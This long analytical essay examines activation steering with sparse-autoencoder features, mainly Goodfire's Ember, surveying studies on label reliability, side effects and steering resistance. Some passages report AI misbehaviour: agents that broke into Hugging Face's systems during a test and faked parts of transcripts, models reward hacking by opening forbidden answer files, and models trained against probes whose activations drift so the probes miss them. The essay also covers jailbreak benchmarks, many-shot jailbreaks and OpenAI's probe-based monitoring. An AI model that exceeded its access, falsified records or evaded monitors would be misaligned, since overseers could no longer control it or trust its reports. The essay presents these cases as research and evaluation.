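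Goodfire tested the model on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) created this benchmark because jailbreak developers often exaggerated their success. Their paper, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable, so an answer may contain no refusal and still be useless to an attacker. The benchmark's scorer therefore checks for a refusal and also rates how specific and convincing the answer is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) confirmed that the choice of scorer can change whether a jailbreak appears to work, and found that StrongREJECT's scorer performed well on both datasets in the study.

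Goodfire named the source of its prompts but didn't say what scored the answers. If the scorer counted useless answers as successful jailbreaks, it would have overstated both the danger before steering and the benefit when steering turned those answers into refusals. The company's written accounts give no jailbreak rates with or without steering, and the accompanying notebook page, *Jailbreak Resistance*, also describes the improvement only as drastic. Neither account mentions a comparison with a system prompt that warns the model about jailbreaks, or a test on harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on jailbreak prompts.

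The trigger is the most promising part of the design. O'Brien and colleagues found that steering refusal features made Phi-3 Mini harder to jailbreak but could lower its benchmark scores. If the trigger turns up the refusal feature only for jailbreaks, ordinary users should not notice any change.

But that depends on how often the trigger goes off by mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and the trigger catches 95% of jailbreaks but also reacts to 1% of other requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch 950 jailbreaks and react to 9,990 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of the requests that met stronger refusals would be legitimate. These numbers are invented, but Goodfire published no real ones.

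The claim about latency and cost is easier to believe. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so reading one feature with a ReLU encoder takes about that many multiplications, and adding the feature's direction takes about as many again. The model itself needs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token. A warning in the system prompt adds tokens to every request, and a second model that screens requests costs even more. But a server that checks conditions and applies different edits for different customers could be slower than one built purely for speed. Customers pay by the token, so steering can also change their bill by making answers longer or shorter.

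### Conscious Llama

Ho's example of deep customisation was Conscious Llama, a steered model from Goodfire's September 2024 preview. Goodfire had changed several features to make the model engage deeply with questions about consciousness, which Ho said the base model does not do. His evidence was a screenshot of one response.

One response shows that the steered model can answer in this way, but not how often it does, or whether a prompt could have produced the same behaviour. Goodfire also reported no test of Conscious Llama's general ability. It had said that the preview as a whole minimised the loss of performance, but had published no benchmark scores to support this.

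Later work suggests that a prompt can substantially change how a model answers. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, without mentioning consciousness. They then asked what the subjective experience was, if any. Depending on the model, between 66% and 100% of the answers claimed some experience. Without that preparation, six of the models never made the claim, while Claude 4 Opus always did. Goodfire had steered a different model, so this is only indirect evidence against Ho's claim.

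Berg and colleagues also used Goodfire's API to steer Llama 3.3 70B. After giving the model the same prompt about focusing, they varied six features related to deception and role-play from −0.6 to 0.6, with ten runs at each setting, and asked whether it was conscious. It nearly always said yes with the features turned down, and did so far less often with them turned up. They ran the same kind of steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, to see whether it affected truthfulness in general. This is better evidence that Ember could change a model's behaviour than anything in Ho's essay. They combined steering with a prompt, as Ho had recommended.

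### A classifier that does not steer

When Goodfire launched Ember, it also presented a classifier that judged the sentiment of financial news with 75% accuracy. The classifier reads the strength of three features, such as "business expansion", and passes the numbers to a decision tree, which sorts the news by a short series of thresholds. This is not evidence for steering, because nothing in the language model changes.

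Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features* contains the code for an earlier version on Llama 3 8B. Its best three-feature tree had a balanced accuracy of about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The program tried 98,770 combinations and kept the one that scored best on the test data, so its accuracy would probably be lower on new text. Anyone who chooses a steering feature by trying many on the same test prompts will make the same mistake.

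### What a buyer should ask for

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, complained that researchers had mostly evaluated steering through subjective demonstrations. Goodfire described a more systematic method in a footnote to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored steered answers from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as pirate speech and melancholy, on prompts that included greetings, creative writing and factual questions. But the announcement gave no scores and mentioned no comparison with prompting. The company's pirate test had also shown that such a judge can reward an answer in which every fact is wrong.

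Before accepting that steering leaves performance, latency and cost unaffected, a buyer would need to see:

- A stated behaviour and a way to score it, both chosen before the test. "More concise" is too vague, but anyone can check whether an answer has fewer than 80 words and includes every step the customer needs.
- Prompts that resemble real use and that nobody used to choose the feature or its strength. Pres and colleagues steered a model to accept changes to its programming. It agreed to a change when the question was multiple-choice, but not when it had to answer the same question in its own words.
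- A baseline, meaning the same model without steering and with the best prompt that someone could write in the time spent on choosing features.
- A capability benchmark at the strength the customer will use, with enough questions to detect a small loss. For a model that scores about 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way on 200 questions and 2.2 points on 1,319. Using the same questions with and without steering usually narrows it. Vitenko also decided before testing that a loss of more than 2 points would be too much.
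- Repeated runs on many prompts. If a steered model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%, while a single success like Bissell's email demonstration shows almost nothing.
- The response time and the number of tokens per request, on the same hardware and under a normal load, with steering on and off.

A few good examples are not enough to show that steering works reliably. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven shifted behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and often went the opposite way.

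The result of a single example can also depend on chance. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-sighted choices and offered it a car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39% at the deciding word, so the steering could easily have seemed to work in another run.

The capability test, at least, would have cost only about $2 at Ember's later price for its larger model. That assumes running all 1,319 GSM8K problems with and without steering, at about 400 tokens per problem.

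## The case for steering as a research tool

Some of the sharpest criticism of steering as a product comes from Goodfire itself. In February 2026 its head of product, Myra Deng, told Latent Space that steering with Ember, the company's first API, "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning", which require no knowledge of the model's internals. She gave no figures. Goodfire had just raised $150 million to pursue newer methods, so she had some reason to present Ember as a first attempt. Still, companies rarely say that their own product did worse than prompting.

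Six months later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, called steering "cheating as a solution", though he thought it was great as causal proof that researchers had found a mechanism that matters. Deng was describing how well steering had worked so far, which a better method could improve, but Balsam's objection would apply even if steering worked perfectly, because the model would still have the fault that steering was meant to correct.

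### What a steering experiment can prove

A feature's label records only a correlation. The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could have been active on every faulty program without affecting the later layers. To find out whether a feature contributes to the output, a researcher has to change it while keeping the prompt and the weights the same. Templeton and colleagues did this by both strengthening and suppressing the feature. Claude invented an error when the feature was strengthened, which shows that the feature can produce the behaviour. It overlooked a real error when the feature was suppressed, which suggests that the model relied on the feature to detect mistakes.

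A prompt can't isolate a feature in this way. Telling the model that the code has a bug would also change what it reports, but it would alter many features at once, and nobody could tell which mattered. Bissell called steering a "proof point that these concepts do exist" and perhaps the most coarse-grained glimpse of what full control over a model's concepts would look like.

A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so a researcher should compare the feature's effect with that of a random direction of the same length. A push far beyond the feature's normal range gives later layers an activation they would never ordinarily receive, so the result may reveal little about ordinary use. Finding no effect is also ambiguous. If later layers restore the missing feature, as Goodfire's engineers suspected, the model could depend on a concept even though removing one copy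 of it changes nothing.

Steering doesn't have to work nearly as well in research as it does in a product. A researcher can try 50 features, discard the 45 that do nothing, and learn something from the other five. It doesn't matter much if the steered model also gets worse at arithmetic, as long as the effect under study is clear. A customer needs the chosen feature to work on nearly every request, including requests nobody thought to test, and has to accept whatever else it changes.

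Some experiments would be very hard to do without steering. Cameron Berg, whose team had steered Llama's deception features through Goodfire's API, has since studied whether models can notice changes to their own activations. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the models apparently couldn't tell whether someone had injected a concept, but could accurately say which concept it was. Berg could not have introduced the concept in a prompt, because the prompt would have given away the answer.

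Bissell described another use, in a paper by Eric Bigelow, Goodfire's Ekdeep Singh Lubana and others. A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with examples of a model doing something it should refuse, until the model being prompted does it too. The researchers used steering experiments to predict how many examples a jailbreak would need. Steering is used here for measurement, and the prediction would be useful even to a safety team that never intended to deploy a steered model.

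Steering requires access to the model, which investigators do not always have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* how the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not run the main model involved. METR found that the agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. With access to the model, the investigators could have looked for a feature connected with something like avoiding detection and checked whether turning it down changed what the agents did. Instead, they mostly had to rely on what the agents had written about themselves.

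### The drinker and the neuron

Balsam's example of both the strength and the weakness of steering comes from WeirdChat, the research group Transluce's collection of questions that reliably get strange answers from language models. In one question, the user has had four drinks at a party where everyone else has had eight, is "basically the sober one", and asks whether to drive home, and models consistently answer yes.

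A researcher at Goodfire traced a model's wrong answer to one neuron that wasn't active enough. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, whereas a feature is usually spread over many. This neuron's activity rose with the number of drinks, as it should, but not steeply enough to change the advice. When the researcher turned the neuron up, the model gave the right answer, and Balsam reported no off-target effects.

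This is an impressive diagnosis, because it identifies a specific cause of a dangerous answer and confirms it by changing nothing else. But the steered answer is what Balsam calls a counterfactual. It shows what the model would have said if the neuron had been more active, and the neuron in the model itself remains badly calibrated. The next strange answer will have another cause, which someone will have to trace separately, and Balsam sees no general way to choose such corrections. He compares a model to a neglected codebase, in which some modules communicate when they shouldn't and others don't when they should. Interpretability has become fairly good at taking the code apart, but he thinks putting it back together in a better form is still unsolved. He would like training to produce a model in which the neuron is calibrated correctly from the start.

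The distinction between steering and repair is less sharp than this suggests, because steering can be made permanent. If an operator adds the same amount of a direction to every activation at a layer, an engineer can store that amount as a constant alongside the weights, and the model will behave identically without steering software. An engineer can also permanently strengthen one neuron's influence by multiplying the weights that carry its output. The harder problem is making a change that is right for all the other requests that use the same neuron. If the model also used it to count drinks on a bar bill, for example, a correction that made the advice on driving safer could make the bill wrong. Balsam's remark about off-target effects suggests that the researcher looked for such problems, but Balsam didn't say how many other questions the model had to answer.

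A company with a chatbot might also see no problem with cheating if the answers are right. A system prompt telling the model never to advise anyone to drive after drinking would leave the neuron unchanged too, yet few people would call that cheating. Balsam's standard makes sense for a laboratory that wants to build better models, but it is stricter than the one most customers apply.

### What Goodfire does instead

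Most of Goodfire's later work reads activations without changing them, or uses what it reads to guide training.

| Work | What it does with activations | When it changes the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for Rakuten | Finds personal data in text | Not at all; other software removes the data |
| Monitors for cheating | Detect when a model is exploiting a test | Not at all |
| Feature rewards | Grade factual claims and corrections | During training, and at run time through corrections to the text |
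| Mechanistic Shaping | Penalises unwanted concepts | During training |
| Silico | Runs experiments chosen by the user | Only if the experiment does |

Rakuten uses the filter on its users' queries every day to stop private information from reaching outside providers. Deng and Bissell said that Rakuten could not let Goodfire train on real customers' data, so the engineers had to train on invented examples and hope that the filter would work on real ones. They said the filter also had to handle both English and Japanese, and to mark the exact tokens that contained personal data, because flagging a whole sentence would not show what to remove. They gave no accuracy figures in the interview.

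In this work, simple probes trained directly on raw activations often detected hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data better than classifiers that read SAE features, which Goodfire had expected to do well. Rakuten was an exception, which Deng attributed partly to noisy training data. Bissell concluded that people who already know which behaviour they want to remove are often better off training a probe for it than hoping that an SAE has produced the right feature. Ember's customers may therefore have been steering with imprecise versions of the concepts they wanted.

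Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Probes can detect this signal while the model is working, but someone still has to decide how to respond.

### Probes as a training signal

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses probes in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer, but checking the facts in a biography takes much more work because a person or another model has to look them up.

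The team therefore used Gemini 2.5 with web search just once, to label the true and false claims in a set of answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, and then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. One probe finds factual claims and another predicts whether each is false. If a claim seems false, Gemma corrects or withdraws it, and one of two further probes scores the result for use in training. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

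On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. About 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and another 12.5 came from correcting individual errors after the model had made them. The largest share, 35 points, came from early corrections that stopped the model from building on its mistakes later in the answer. Even without the new training, inserting corrections into the text reduced hallucinations by about 25%.

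Most of the improvement thus occurs at run time and depends on extra text that a monitoring system prompts the model to write. This resembles the Coca-Cola demonstration, in which a feature determined when an instruction was inserted. By Balsam's standard, much of Goodfire's best-known result is also cheating, since the model still makes most of its original errors and then corrects some of them. The result is still useful, and a customer would have no reason to reject it on those grounds.

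The method published in November 2026 puts more of the change into the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call it Mechanistic Shaping. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ ω(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, R is the ordinary loss on the task, ω measures how far the model breaks a rule about some concept, and λ sets how heavily that counts. A rule can concern what the model expresses, such as harmful content, or what it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on gender.

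The rule about reliance is closely related to steering. To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues draw on methods that compare the model's output at its actual activation with its output at altered activations. If altering the gender direction would change the applicant's score, the model relies on gender and is penalised. A steering experiment tests the same counterfactual, but Fel and colleagues use the result to correct the weights. This goes some way towards the repair that Balsam wanted.

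In one early experiment, models had to solve mathematics puzzles with a file of answers available and an instruction not to open it. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that ordinary training led them to look almost every time, while a penalty based on a probe for reward hacking reduced this to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess, where a model that had been free to cheat at mathematics looked at the answers 99% of the time and one trained with the penalty did so less than 1% of the time. In separate tests on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a reliance penalty reduced sycophancy and preserved general abilities. According to Booth, the models were only about 1/300th the size of the largest systems, so the method's value depends largely on whether it scales.

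Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less reliable. The model can lower its penalty by giving different answers, which is the aim, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the same bad answers. When Fel and colleagues blocked the direct route to the second outcome, by not letting the training signal pass back through the probe's score, the original probe stayed largely reliable. When they let the signal through, cheating still fell, but the original probe became much worse at detecting it. A newly trained probe could usually find the concept again. Anyone steering such a model might also have to find the direction again, because the old one may no longer match the concept.

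### A platform for researchers

Goodfire sells this kind of work through Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a model. It markets Silico for diagnosing model failures and improving training. Silico costs $1,000 per user per month, which Balsam said covers about five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Goodfire's direct work with large clients can cost seven figures. One user rescued a training run by editing the weights of a model that had begun to produce the same first token every time. The hosting company Baseten has used Silico to study how to compress the memory that a model keeps of earlier text.

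Ember appealed to developers who wanted to avoid training, while Silico is for people who train or study models. The prices differ accordingly. At Ember's later price for its larger model, a customer would have had to use more than 500 million tokens a month to spend $1,000. Balsam said Goodfire was not yet making significant money from individual subscriptions to Silico, so Silico isn't an obvious commercial success either.

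Goodfire's research priorities have changed along with its products. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam and McGrath describe a move away from SAEs towards the geometric structures that concepts form inside a model. They also describe a programme that uses interpretability to guide training. By May 2026, Goodfire described its work on its home page as understanding, debugging and designing models, and did not mention steering.

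### How the large developers use activations

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also found practical uses for reading activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google uses in the public version of Gemini. The most accurate low-cost arrangement combined probes with a second language model that classifies requests. Booth notes that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

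Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes OpenAI's internal monitoring, which begins with probes that check a model's activations for worrying patterns. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means false alarms. Anything they flag goes to a model that reads the recent conversation, and serious cases go on to an agent that can examine the whole history. The company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also forwards a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

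This arrangement helps explain why reading activations reached production sooner than steering them. A probe can be wrong fairly often and still be useful because a slower, more careful check follows, whereas a steered model's mistake goes straight into the answer. An operator could have another model check every steered answer, but that would remove much of the saving in time and money that made steering attractive.

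Reading activations has limits too, especially in complicated tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a December 2025 post, which Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The team was referring to large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length. Golden Gate Claude and Ember's pirate were chatbots giving fairly short answers, so even complete success with them would have left most of this problem unsolved.

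### Whether Ember's failure counts against the method

Defenders of steering can reasonably argue that Ember was one early product, limited to two models and reliant on SAE features that Goodfire itself later found imprecise. The company evidently still considers steering worth developing. Deng admitted that it had fallen short, but said that the company "went back to the drawing board" to find out how to improve it, and named two colleagues, Lubana and Atticus Geiger, as experts on it. Balsam also believes that steering can work much better if it follows the curved shapes in which models arrange related concepts. At a one-day hackathon with Silico, Goodfire's staff used steering to generate proteins that bind better.

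Goodfire may also have closed Ember partly for commercial reasons. A small company that has raised $150 million needs a large market, and a cheap API for adjusting an ageing Llama model was unlikely to provide one. The closure is therefore weaker evidence than Deng's comparison with prompting and fine-tuning, which at least concerns how well the product worked.

This reply only keeps the question open, but a customer needs a positive reason to choose steering. Most of the successful public demonstrations have involved style. Shawn Wang, one of the hosts of the Latent Space interview, said people associate steering with slang and the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning a model into an expert legal reasoner seemed a huge stretch. Deng did not want steering to remain limited to style either, but she thought something like legal reasoning would require much more sophisticated interventions and breakthroughs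 in learning algorithms. That sounds closer to training than to adjusting a feature while the model runs.

Wang suggested combining steering with further training. A developer could generate answers with various features turned on and off, discard those that steering had spoiled, and train the model on the rest. Customers would then receive an ordinary model that needed no steering.

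## Whether a feature's label predicts what steering it does

Steering with a feature can be reliable in three ways. It is consistent if the intended change appears on most prompts, true to the label if the change is what a user would expect from the label, and contained if the model's other behaviour stays the same. Steering can have one of these properties without the others. For example, steering with Goodfire's pirate feature at a strength of 1 was true to the label but not contained, because the model got many facts wrong. Most studies test only one or two of these properties.

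### Anthropic's study of 29 features

In October 2024, Anthropic tested whether steering a feature has the effect its label suggests and no others. The researchers took 29 features from their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet and steered with each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Most of the labels concerned social bias, discrimination or politics, though a few concerned subjects such as empathy, refusal and Asian food (Durmus et al., 2024, *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*). The researchers ran every test on every feature, so they could find effects that a feature's label did not suggest.

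Two of the tests, MMLU and PubMedQA (which asks about biomedical research), measured general ability. BBQ measures nine kinds of social bias. Its questions typically describe two people, for example an older and a younger person, and ask which of them is bad with technology. Often the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model that picks the older person anyway is relying on a stereotype. The remaining questions asked for opinions on abortion and immigration. All the questions were multiple-choice. The model answered each one ten times, and the researchers treated the share of answers for each option as its probability.

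MMLU scores were highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA scores showed a similar pattern. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. They called this range the "sweet spot" and looked for changes in bias only within it.

Durmus et al. asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at different strengths. Without steering, the model offered six completions, one of which had a male nurse. At a strength of 5, it gave a single completion with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field, though there are many male nurses. At 12, well outside the sweet spot, it talked about women in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence. The answer at 5 discusses gender bias, as the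 label suggests, but no longer includes a completion with a male nurse.

On BBQ, the gender bias score also increased by 10% as the strength of this feature rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic suggested that the model may have dwelt too much on gender, and pointed out that a label identifies a topic but not whether the feature increases or decreases bias. Someone who turned this feature up to make the model fairer would have made it more biased. The age bias score rose even more, by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in discussions of age.

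The political features had larger effects. The table shows how three of them changed the model's answers within the sweet spot. The changes seem to be in percentage points, because Anthropic described a fall from 25% to almost zero as a 25% decrease.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Up 50 | Up 21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Down 47 | Down 25 |
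| Political neutrality and independence | Up 18, from 32% to 50% | Up 24 |

On abortion, the effects of steering the first two features clearly matched their labels. But these effects were measured across the whole range from −5 to 5, so a user who started from the unsteered model would get only part of them.

The anti-abortion feature also had an unexpectedly large effect on immigration answers, changing them by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9. The immigration feature's full label may help to explain the difference. It describes the idea of immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, and a text can discuss that idea in order to reject it.

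Prompts had similar side effects, so these aren't unique to steering, though developers still need to know about them. When Durmus et al. told the model that it generally opposed abortion, 51% of its immigration answers were anti-immigration, compared with 16% when they told it that it generally supported abortion rights. People who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, and the model has probably learned this from their writing.

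Turning up the "political neutrality" feature produced more anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers, which a business would probably not expect from the label. Anthropic interpreted 50% anti-abortion answers as neutral, a reasonable reading for a question with two sides.

The most encouraging results came from two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to lower all nine BBQ bias scores. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy, possibly because a more neutral model more often answers that it can't tell, which is wrong when the text contains the answer.

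Anthropic singled out these two features because they did best of the 29 on this test, so their effect might be smaller on new questions. The 29 also included another feature about impartiality and another about balanced views, with almost the same labels as these two. Anthropic didn't single out either of those, which suggests that a user would have had trouble choosing the right features from the labels alone.

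Anthropic acknowledged that it had tested 29 features out of millions, that multiple-choice questions capture little of how people use a model, and that ten samples per question gave noisy results. It had not tried SAEs of different sizes, and suspected that a larger one might contain more precise features. The researchers concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active do not necessarily correspond to how steering it changes the output, and that steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes".

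The second lesson is a fair warning that steering a feature can have effects beyond its label, but some features matched their labels better than the lesson suggests. The study reported averages, so its results can't show whether steering is consistent. A 10% rise in a bias score could come from a small change on every question or from large changes in both directions that partly cancel out.

### Why a label and an effect can differ

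A feature's label describes what activates it, so it may not predict how steering the feature changes the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but turning it up makes the model more likely to write about war. This may be because the feature seems to help the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A user who knew only what activates the feature might turn it up to get more business vocabulary, and would be surprised by the result.

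Some features mainly record what the model has just read. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes one in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model that responds to the word "primary". Moderate steering had no noticeable effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature's label is correct, but later layers use the feature to predict the next word, so turning it up doesn't make the model write about primary things. Another feature, in a later layer, made the model write fluently about hair, although the words that activated it most had nothing to do with hair. A label based on those words would not have predicted this effect.

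Arad and colleagues examined 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of a model mostly reflected the input, while those in the last third mostly affected the output. Few did both strongly, so choosing features by their effect on output improved steering considerably.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how often a feature's label describes the effect of steering with it. They steered a model with one feature and then with two others chosen at random, and had a judge model pick which of the three sets of texts matched the first feature's label. Picking at random would be right 33% of the time. With labels written from texts that activate the feature, the judge was right about 49% of the time for features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. A judge that matched roughly a quarter of the features correctly and picked at random for the rest would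 get the same score. Labels written from the tokens that a feature promotes raised the score to about 57%.

This is a harsh test, because the texts were at most 25 tokens long and some features may have no recognisable effect for a label to describe. The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one label was broader than the other or the two described different aspects of the same feature. All of these labels had already passed the researchers' tests, so agreement is probably lower among ordinary features.

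Making features easier to interpret only partly solves the problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable their features were and how well the SAEs steered models. At that correlation, the more interpretable of two SAEs would also steer better about 65% of the time.

### What a test at one strength can miss

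Researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) proposes a grid of tests instead. Each column is a different strength, and the rows are the single feature, several features together, and random directions that disturb the activation by a similar amount.

One of their features, in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, 12 times at each steering strength.

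| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the disclaimer feature was turned up or down, although turning it up should have produced more of them, or at least no fewer. At 500, the model tended to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so damage to the text may account for part of the change.

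The researchers found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B. When they turned a similar feature down to −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. About 89% of the answers were free of heavy repetition. As the study says, the label covers only part of the feature's effect, since it predicted the drop in disclaimers but not the switch to "we". The Gemma result is therefore better evidence that steering has effects beyond the label than that the label is wrong. The Qwen result does contradict the label, but it consists mostly of damaged text. The researchers searched 50 Qwen features and found only one more candidate, which they rejected after reading its outputs. They do not estimate how common such cases are.

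Steering several features at once caused problems that did not appear when each was steered alone. The researchers chose three Qwen features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. When they turned any one of them down to −500, the model could still write a tomato soup recipe. When they turned down all three, it produced a recipe for "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP" with "Tomato Vc. 100+" as the main ingredient. Meaningless codes like this appeared in 7 of 72 answers, against 6 of 2,400 when the researchers steered the model in random directions that distorted the activations about as much. The three labels give no reason to expect that turning these features down would disrupt a soup recipe.

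The damage from steering three features at once may not come from combining them, because three features together also make a larger push than one. On Llama 3.1 8B, 20.8% of answers to ordinary requests broke down with three features, compared with 12.5% with a single feature pushed equally hard, though each group had only 24 answers. Random pushes of that size broke none of 120 answers. Whatever the cause, a business that sets several features at once needs to test them together.

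Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the usual detectors for broken text, which check for loops and very short answers, can miss a severe loss of vocabulary in steered text. The detectors flagged nothing at some settings where the variety of vocabulary had fallen to about a third of normal. Studies that rely on them may overestimate how strongly a feature can safely be steered. Anthropic's sweet spot has a similar weakness because it is based mainly on multiple-choice scores, which don't reveal repetitive writing.

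### Whether the effect appears on most prompts

The best evidence on consistency comes from steering vectors computed from examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs in many of its datasets. Braun and colleagues later put the share at about a third across 36 datasets, using Llama 2 7B, with a range of 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

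Both studies used multiple-choice questions. Braun and colleagues measured the model's relative preference for two answers, so a shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer. The failures were partly predictable. Each vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired examples, and vectors worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. When the differences were scattered, their average represented none of them well. Some behaviours may have no single direction in the model, in which case an SAE feature would probably be inconsistent too.

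Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, directly measured how consistently steering an SAE feature changes a model's predictions. Duan added a feature's direction at the last token of many different passages and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. A consistency of 1 would mean that the scores changed in the same proportions every time. Groups of features averaged between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2 small but only about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, so adding the same direction had quite different effects on different passages in the larger model. Size may not be the reason for the difference, because the models had different types of SAE. A change at one token also may not reflect what happens over a whole answer.

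### When the model returns to the question

Steering can also lose its effect partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models while asking them to explain various subjects, using features unrelated to those subjects. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

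In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was turned up. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, although the steering was still on. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

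Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers without steering included a restart. The researchers call the behaviour endogenous steering resistance, meaning resistance that comes from within the model.

Reading its own strange text is evidently enough to make the model start again, although the name might suggest that it detects the interference. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the beginnings of these off-topic answers to an unsteered copy of the model and let it continue. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for comparable steered answers, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 50% under steering.

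It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart. In another experiment, the researchers scored text that the model wrote under steering. It averaged 8.7 with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after a real restart. Relevant preceding text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The researchers also used Goodfire's Ember to find 26 features that differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while setting comparable random features to zero did not reduce successful corrections.

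A rate of 3.8% is not alarming for a company that sells steering, because no customer would want to use features that are irrelevant to the question at a strength that ruins most answers. However, the rate counts only explicit restarts, so it misses any answer that drifted back to the subject without comment. The experiment also used an SAE for layer 50 but steered at layer 33. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the result, because vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

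When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. This effect of prompting is more relevant to customers, because many businesses give their chatbots a similar instruction. If they also steer the chatbot towards something it treats as off-topic, the prompt and the steering could work against each other. The researchers did not test steering that was relevant to the user's request, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

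### Forecasting side effects

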